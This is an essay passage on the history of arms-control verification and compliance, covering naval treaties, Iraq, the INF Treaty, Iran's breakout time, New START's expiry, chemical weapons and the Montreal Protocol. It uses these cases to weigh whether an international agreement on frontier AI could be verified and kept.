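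Iraq is a more troubling case because it did have inspectors. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at its main research centre. Inspectors visited the centre's declared buildings about twice a year and found nothing missing. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used giant magnets. The United States had tried this method during the Second World War and abandoned it as wasteful, so hardly anyone was looking for it.

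The inspectors learned of the programme only because Iraq lost a war in 1991. The Security Council then gave them the right to go almost anywhere, and that June they photographed the magnets on trucks as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. By then the programme was roughly nine years old and perhaps one to three years from a bomb.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that the discovery showed inspections of declared sites could miss undeclared sites and equipment bought abroad. The remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the IAEA much broader access to information and places. But a state has to consent to the protocol and can later withdraw its consent. Allison and Herzog observe that better detection tools have tended to arrive in bursts, each after a crisis had shown that the old ones were inadequate.

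The third case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which once had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. By American accounts, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008.

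In 2018, the US director of national intelligence explained how Russia had tested the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over a short distance from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

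The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied violating the treaty and later said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, such as placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729 by the time the United States withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

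The violation was only one reason the treaty ended. China had never joined and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s that their neighbours could have weapons that Russia couldn't, and some American officials wanted to be free to match China.

Firm knowledge of these violations reached the other side fourteen years after the convention entered into force, nine years after the enrichment effort began and five years after the first flight test. In the repeated weapon example, a state that gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before will keep its promise only if detection takes less than about six and a half years. By that threshold, cheating was worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third. The comparison is rough, because the example's payoffs are invented and detection brought no automatic punishment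 in the real cases. But fourteen years is longer than most leaders stay in office, so few of them would have feared facing the consequences of the violation themselves.

### Building up inside the rules, then leaving

Allison and Herzog borrow three terms for how states pursue nuclear weapons. A *hiding* state builds in secret, as Iraq did. A *sprinting* state builds as fast as it can and doesn't care who sees. A *hedging* state develops the technology under cover of a legal civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. Hedging is attractive when inspections are good, since there is no violation to find. The danger is that a hedging state will leave the agreement and start to sprint.

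On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. It had already been preparing for the treaty's end within the rules. Its shipyards were laying down submarine tenders that they could later convert into aircraft carriers, and its naval staff had asked for designs of a battleship far beyond the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. That battleship, the *Yamato*, displaced about 64,000 tons. Japan didn't start building it until November 1937, nearly a year after the treaty had expired.

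The London compromise of 1930, which was meant to placate Japanese admirals, also gave Japan a reason not to delay its exit beyond 1935. As Dingman explains, the United States had agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so Japan would have 72 percent of American strength in 1935 and a falling share after that.

Dingman traces Japan's exit from the naval treaties to a struggle inside its navy. Japan had not signed in 1922 with a plan to leave. Admiral Kanji Katō had opposed the 1922 ratio from the start and wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as America's. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty approved, and was shot within weeks. Katō's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. By the second London conference, Japan was demanding full equality. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the *Los Angeles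 Times* cheerfully announced a naval race.

The other governments weren't trying very hard to save the treaty. Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft. Governments that had cut naval spending in the 1920s to restore prosperity now thought building warships might restore it. Japan's exit also freed its rivals from the treaty's limits. In 1922, Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in return for a ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific, which kept American bases away. That ban expired with the rest of the treaty. Hamaguchi had correctly warned that rejecting compromise would start an arms race Japan couldn't win.

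North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and allowed inspections in 1992, and the IAEA soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. When the agency asked to see two more sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision one day before the three months' notice ran out. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium plant in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

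When North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it had a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium, and some 8,000 used fuel rods containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. Inspectors had monitored the rods for eight years, so other countries knew roughly how much plutonium they contained, but this didn't stop North Korea from extracting it. The Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006 and now has dozens.

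North Korea combined two methods, since it had apparently hidden some plutonium and an enrichment effort while its main plant was under seal. The seals worked as long as North Korea wanted the deal, but they left the plant in place.

### Breakout time

A state can use the same enrichment machines to produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Nuclear analysts therefore estimate its *breakout time*, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it openly broke or left its agreements.

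Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by removing atoms of other isotopes, and most of the effort comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Enriching to 3.67 percent, a level for power stations, means removing about 810 of the others, which leaves about 190 atoms in total. At 60 percent only about 12 atoms are left, and removing 4 more is enough to reach 90 percent.

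Breakout time, the time a country needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. The 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers limited both Iran's centrifuges and the enrichment work it could do in advance. It cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060 of an old type. It also limited enrichment to 3.67 percent for fifteen years, and the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium gas (about 203 kilograms of uranium). Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and several tonnes of enriched uranium, and American officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months. They designed the limits to extend it to about a year.

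The next table applies the standard enrichment formula to those 5,060 centrifuges, assuming 0.9 units of work per machine per year and no time lost rearranging them. The target is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon.

| Starting material | Work remaining (units) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,400 | 14 months |
| The permitted stockpile, then natural uranium | 4,400 | 12 months |
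| As much 3.67% uranium as needed | 1,460 | 4 months |
| As much 20% uranium as needed | 290 | 3 weeks |
| As much 60% uranium as needed | 62 | 5 days |

The cap on Iran's stockpile was as important as the cap on its centrifuges. If Iran had kept the same 5,060 centrifuges but a few extra tonnes of reactor fuel, it would have been four months away from having enough material for a bomb.

A long breakout time helps only if other governments learn early that a breakout has begun. Inspectors under the deal had daily access to the main enrichment plant, so other governments could have expected to have most of the year to respond. Breakout time also covers only the production of enough uranium for a weapon. Building a working weapon takes longer, perhaps many months more, but Allison and Herzog point out that this last stage can happen in small laboratories and is hard to observe, which is why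 inspectors concentrate on the uranium.

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal objected mainly that its limits would expire. Those on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years and those on the stockpile after fifteen. Iran could hedge by complying fully until then and afterwards have a large legal programme with a breakout time of weeks. The objection was sound, but the United States left the deal before the limits expired, so we don't know whether Iran would have done this.

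### Leaving openly

Most arms treaties contain a clause that lets a party leave. Nuclear treaties usually allow a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give notice and usually state its reasons, but no court can rule them inadequate.

| Agreement | Notice required | How it ended, or lost a party |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, ending it two years later |
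| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Still in force; North Korea left in January 2003, claiming that one day was enough |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The US gave notice in December 2001 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | The US gave notice in February 2019 |
| 2015 Iran deal | None specified | The US announced its exit in May 2018 |
| New START | 3 months | No one gave notice; Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |

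Drafters include withdrawal clauses because governments wouldn't sign without them. The notice period is supposed to give the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its exit. How much time they need depends on how quickly that state can do what the treaty prohibited. A battleship took four years to build, so two years' notice gave Japan's rivals about six years before they would face a new one. North Korea could start reprocessing its fuel rods within weeks, so the required three months' notice would have been short even if it had observed it.

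The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that a country able to block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through the defences. Each superpower could keep 100 interceptors at a single site, and neither could defend its whole territory. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

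When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither side had been caught cheating, and the United States had not needed to stockpile interceptors in secret. It had wanted a nationwide missile defence for years, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences. The United States has since fielded 44 long-range interceptors on its soil. That is fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed, but they are split between Alaska and California and meant to defend the entire country, and the treaty prohibited both a second site and a nationwide defence.

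Russia's immediate response was mild. The day after the exit took effect, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads and so repaired part of the damage from SALT I. Its larger response came sixteen years later, in 2018, when Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a manoeuvring glide vehicle, as the answer to American missile defence.

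The Iran deal was easier to leave than a treaty because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, called it too weak and too short, and in May 2018 he announced that the United States would leave and restore its sanctions.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. It reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. By the summer of 2024 the US secretary of state put its breakout time at one or two weeks. The IAEA also lost much of its ability to monitor the program. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which the Iraqi case had produced, and stopped giving early notice of new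 nuclear facilities. Each side could say the other had broken the deal, since the United States left while Iran was complying and Iran then openly did what the deal was meant to prevent.

### Iran since the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June.

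The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also ended most of the inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. It agreed to new procedures in September, then cancelled them in November, two months after Britain, France and Germany had brought back UN sanctions under the 2015 deal. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* shows that by February 2026 inspectors had entered most of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station.

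In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month. In mid-November, Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that the agency hadn't been able to verify the stockpile in the seventeen months since the bombing. The agency's head said in March that a significant amount was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from before the second war had shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance. The agency also says it doesn't know the exact location of the plant that inspectors were about to visit.

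Nobody can now calculate Iran's breakout time. It may be years if all the centrifuges are gone, but the last row of the table shows that even 500 of the old machines would need only about seven weeks if they started with uranium enriched to 60 percent. The strikes removed a large, visible capacity to enrich but left an unknown amount of nearly weapons-grade uranium that no one is monitoring. Iraq's secret programme grew after the country was bombed in 1981, which suggests that Iran's might too, though Iran in 2026 has been hit much harder.

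Iran says it is firmly committed to resuming inspections once conditions permit, but that this can't happen while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites. The fighting has settled into a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, as Croucher (2026) describes it in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

Iran is still a member of the NPT, but in September its lawmakers submitted a bill to leave, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quotes a senior member of parliament still calling for withdrawal in mid-November. Threatening to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving, since the threat is one of the few things it can still bargain with. If Iran did leave, its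 legal duty to admit inspectors would end, as North Korea's did.

### How New START ran out

New START, in force from February 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to eighteen inspections a year. The two countries stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

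The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American compliance report for 2024, which judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Without inspections, the United States could not be more certain. An excess that small would have had no military importance. The loss of inspections mattered more, because the United States had to rely on intelligence agencies for a question that visits could have helped settle.

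The United States and Russia had already used the one five-year extension that New START allowed. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, and Trump said that it sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know*, this ended nearly half a century of treaties between the two countries.

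Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated" and asked for a new, modernised treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have ended in August. When reporters asked the White House press secretary whether a temporary agreement existed, she answered "Not to my knowledge" (TWZ, *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, 2026).

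Nothing has replaced the treaty. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said at the end of September that talks should have begun "yesterday". On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

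Trump wants China to join the next nuclear arms treaty. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that this will be difficult because China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Equal limits would either let China expand greatly or require the other two to cut most of their warheads. Unequal limits would give China a lower limit than the other two, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan a lower limit on capital ships than the United States and Britain.

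### Secrecy, law and changes of government

| Escape | Secret? | Legal? | Did power or government change first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, 1920s | No | Yes | No |
| Multiple warheads, 1970s | No | Yes | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Iraqi enrichment | Yes | No | No |
| Russia's 9M729 | Yes | No | Partly; China and others had built such missiles |
| Japan's exit, 1934–36 | Only in its preparations | Yes | Yes; the treaty's opponents took over the navy |
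| North Korea's exit, 2003 | Partly | Disputed | Partly; its 1994 deal had collapsed |
| US exit from the ABM Treaty | No | Yes | Yes; a new president and a weaker Russia |
| US exit from the Iran deal | No | Disputed | Yes; a new president |
| Russia's suspension of New START | No | Disputed | No, but war had ended cooperation |

Only three of these ten cases were mainly secret, and that count is biased because the list can't include secret violations that nobody discovered. The three came to light through a defector, a lost war and foreign intelligence. Routine inspections caught none of them, but that doesn't show that inspections are useless. There were no inspectors in the Soviet Union under the 1972 convention or in Russia under the INF Treaty after 2001, and those in Iraq visited only the sites it had declared. North Korea's false plutonium figures, by contrast, came out within months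 of the first inspections there.

Unlike the states that left openly, the secret violators (the Soviet Union, Iraq and Russia) wanted the other parties to keep complying while they broke the agreement. A state that leaves openly gives up that advantage. Japan's exit released the United States from the ban on Pacific bases, and the US exit freed Iran from the limits on its uranium. Leaving openly therefore makes sense mainly for a state that expects to do well in unrestrained competition or no longer cares what the others do. The United States was well placed to compete in 2001 and believed it was in 2018. Japan's admirals believed the same of their country in 1934, but they were mistaken.

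When a new government or faction caused a state to escape an agreement, the people who had signed it had not planned to escape. The American negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal spent two years working out how to detect Iranian cheating and what the consequences would be. The United States left the deal less than three years after it was signed, following an election, and the deal contained no penalty for a US withdrawal.

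## Why some arms-control agreements held

Governments keep most of their treaties. The international lawyer Louis Henkin famously wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. If they do so without a court to compel them, an AI agreement might need less inspection and punishment than models of repeated games imply. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about whether the record supports that conclusion.

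### What good compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the best-known optimistic case for treaty compliance in *On compliance*. They concede that nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a percentage. They still find it useful to assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Negotiating a treaty takes years, during which each government's ministries argue over the terms, so the final text already reflects much of what the government wants. Afterwards, officials follow the rules by routine because they don't have time to keep reconsidering whether to comply.

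They also argue that other states react more strongly to an action when it breaks a promise. Without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have led the United States to build its own or take some other limited step. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility on all issues and endangered cooperation for years. Signing therefore lowers the payoff from building. But a state can avoid much of this reaction by giving notice of withdrawal first, as the United States did in 2001.

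Chayes and Chayes think that states that break treaties usually did not plan to. The treaty's wording may be vague, the government may be unable to do what it promised, or its economy may have changed. Punishment does little to fix these problems. Clearer rules, technical help and more openness work better.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance with treaties is high but object that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier pieces.

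A record of high compliance can be misleading, because governments tend to sign the treaties they expect to keep. Suppose they are considering 100 treaties, 40 that require little and 60 that require a lot. Without penalties for cheating, they would keep 95 percent of the easy treaties and 40 percent of the hard ones. Expecting this, they sign all 40 easy treaties but only 5 hard ones, and they keep 38 of the easy treaties and 2 of the hard ones. Overall compliance is 40 out of 45, or 89 percent, which might lead an observer to conclude that penalties are unnecessary, even though the next hard treaty would still have only a 40 percent chance of being kept.

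Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as cuts get deeper.

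Most of these arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, for example, let each superpower increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened the penalties for breaking the agreement. Under the old trade rules, a country accused of breaking its commitments could veto retaliation. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

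The INF Treaty and START don't fit this pattern so well. Both made deep cuts without formal penalties, and START reduced strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing and might have cut them without the treaties. Their caution is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to refute, since governments seldom agree to deep cuts unless something has changed.

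They also doubt that most violations are innocent. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced under the Washington Naval Treaty, which is hard to blame on vague wording. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, but the United States could point to an unclear clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Another of their examples, the battleship *Yamato*, doesn't count as a violation because the treaty had already expired.

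An AI pause would be a very deep agreement, since it would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing their most valuable work. The good compliance record of ordinary treaties, which demand less, is therefore weak evidence that a pause would hold. The few treaties that demanded a lot are better evidence, and it helps to know why there are so few.

### When inspections are too dangerous to accept

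Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because a rival's inspectors would learn things that could help the rival win a war. They find the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by allowing such inspections.

In their model, one state can secretly try to build a new weapon, and the other can respond by arming or attacking. Each attempt to build the weapon takes resources and may fail. The second state rewards restraint by offering better terms in their dispute, and withdraws the offer if it discovers an attempt.

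Suppose the reward is worth 10 to the first state, the weapon is worth 50, and each attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected gain from trying is 4 (a tenth of 50, minus the cost). The state loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails and inspectors catch it. For the expected loss to be at least 4, inspectors have to catch at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the expected gain rises to 9, and inspectors have to catch about 88 percent of failed attempts for the expected loss to match it.

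Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. There is also a maximum, the *security requirement*, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If the first state can safely allow enough access for inspectors to catch 60 percent of failed attempts, the two states can reach a deal in the first case but not in the second. The cases differ only in how quickly a secret project is likely to succeed. Anything that speeds up AI research therefore makes an AI agreement harder to inspect safely, even if the rivals trust each other as much as before.

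In the model, if inspectors could see cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The inspecting state would learn of an attempt immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty, so the treaty would save money without weakening its military position. In the earlier calculation, a decisive prize could make restraint impossible because the cheater had time to win before being discovered.

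Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases, one of which is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

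Between the world wars, governments could count battleships without inspectors, but checking limits on aircraft would have required visits to factories that could produce both airliners and bombers. Britain opposed such visits because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

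In the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count the missiles. Agreement also depended on verification in the test-ban talks, which Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative*. By early 1963 the dispute had come down to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they banned tests in the air, underwater and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

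The arms races in these three histories account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The fear of inspectors didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, since governments also had quarrels that no inspection scheme would have settled. Battleships were also a little harder to monitor than Coe and Vaynman suggest. According to a history that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Coe and Vaynman reply, in effect, that small excesses didn't matter and that nobody could have hidden a large one.

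Deals are probably easiest between two open societies, and the United States and China are not both open. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (October 2026) that Washington was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites as China's arsenal grew. The terms would be the same for both, but China has far fewer warheads, so it would have more to fear from revealing where some of them are.

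### The INF Treaty's good years

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites couldn't reliably track. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories and stealth technology, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal.

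In the second round, the two sides settled for less inspection. Each would station inspectors permanently at only one of the other's factories, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The system could have missed some cheating, but in the model, inspectors only have to catch enough cheating to make it unattractive. Both governments could also accept what these inspectors would see.

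Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. Coe and Vaynman report that these leaders came to think their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. More generally, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership changes and other political upheavals can make arms control possible, even though they also make a rival harder to predict.

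By May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States had destroyed 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside the gates of a factory in Utah, and up to 30 American inspectors lived outside one at Votkinsk in Russia. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and later 10. By June 1994, the agency had counted 749 inspections by the United States and 554 by the Soviet Union and its successors.

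Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up a thousand more missiles than the United States. In return, the United States gave up the Pershing II missiles it had based in West Germany, which could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes of launch. Both countries kept their missiles on submarines and aircraft, so neither lost its ability to retaliate. The treaty restrained both sides for about twenty years, until Russia started testing a banned missile.

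### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and almost every country has joined. Eight states declared stockpiles, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required less change from states than it appears to. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the treaty. For the United States, giving them up was close to a dominant strategy, as it had been with biological weapons. The convention had more effect on what the United States could expect of other countries than on its own choice, particularly in the case of Russia, which had the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes.

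Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying their stockpiles. The deadline was 2007, or 2012 with the longest extension allowed, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Burning nerve agent safely was slow and expensive, and American communities objected to incinerators nearby. Other members didn't punish either country, and Western governments helped pay for Russia's plants. Chayes and Chayes describe this type of violation and recommend this kind of response.

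Patience didn't work with Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country within a year, but it had kept some back. A sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the government responsible. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, but another chemical attack followed a year later. The convention's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what was left.

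Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons because it feared an attack, and kept the rest because it was fighting for survival and still had a use for them. Its declaration was incomplete, like Iraq's before 1991, and Russia's may have been too. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

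Two features of the Chemical Weapons Convention encouraged countries to join. When inspectors demand access to a suspicious site, the host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Members must also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

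### The treaty that made joining pay

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty, faced a problem similar to that of arms control. CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Each country would benefit if the others stopped making CFCs, whether or not it stopped too.

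At first, the Montreal Protocol only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett doubted that this had achieved much more than those countries would have done anyway, and Downs and colleagues quote him to illustrate a shallow treaty. An earlier estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency supports his view. It put the cost of the cuts to the United States, the largest user, at about $21 billion and the benefits to the country at about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country made them.

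Poorer countries had much less reason to give up cheap refrigeration. In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett credits the protocol's trade measures with bringing them in. Members had to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost more trade as others joined. Suppose switching to other chemicals costs a country 2, and being the only country outside would cost it 5 in lost trade. If members make up 20 percent of its market, it loses only 1 by staying out. Above 40 percent, it does better to join.

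Everyone joining and everyone staying out can therefore both be equilibria, and the problem is getting from the second to the first. The protocol helped by taking effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world use had ratified it, so no country had to start alone. The threat against outsiders was believable because members gained from carrying it out. If they hadn't carried it out, factories could have moved to countries outside the protocol and sold the same goods back to members.

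In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and the rich countries set up a fund to cover the poor countries' extra costs. China and India, which had refused to join without such a fund, joined over the next two years. Every member of the United Nations now belongs. The cuts got deeper as the rewards and penalties grew, which is what Downs and colleagues would predict. It also helped that chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell at a profit.

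The protocol's biggest known violation came to light in 2018, when scientists measuring the air found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments claimed to have almost stopped producing it by 2010. A second team used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the gas because it was cheap. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level.

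No one had to impose trade penalties. The Chinese government seems to have failed to control its factories rather than planned the violation, so this case also fits Chayes and Chayes's argument, although local officials may have known more than they admitted. The violation still took about five years to discover, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the open air.

### What AI has in common with these cases

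| | INF missiles | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes, with inspectors | Declared stocks, yes; hidden ones, no | Yes, from air samples | Chips and data centres, mostly; algorithms, no |
| Is inspection tolerable? | Yes, at listed sites | Yes, if hosts can cover secrets | Yes | Disputed |
| Is there a substitute? | Missiles at sea and on aircraft | Conventional weapons | New chemicals | Existing and specialised AI, for some uses |
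| Is there a penalty for staying out? | No | Trade limits | Trade bans | None yet |

AI resembles these cases most in its hardware, but counting chips doesn't reveal what people are doing with them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that arms control is hardest when a technology's civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems, as aircraft did in the 1930s.

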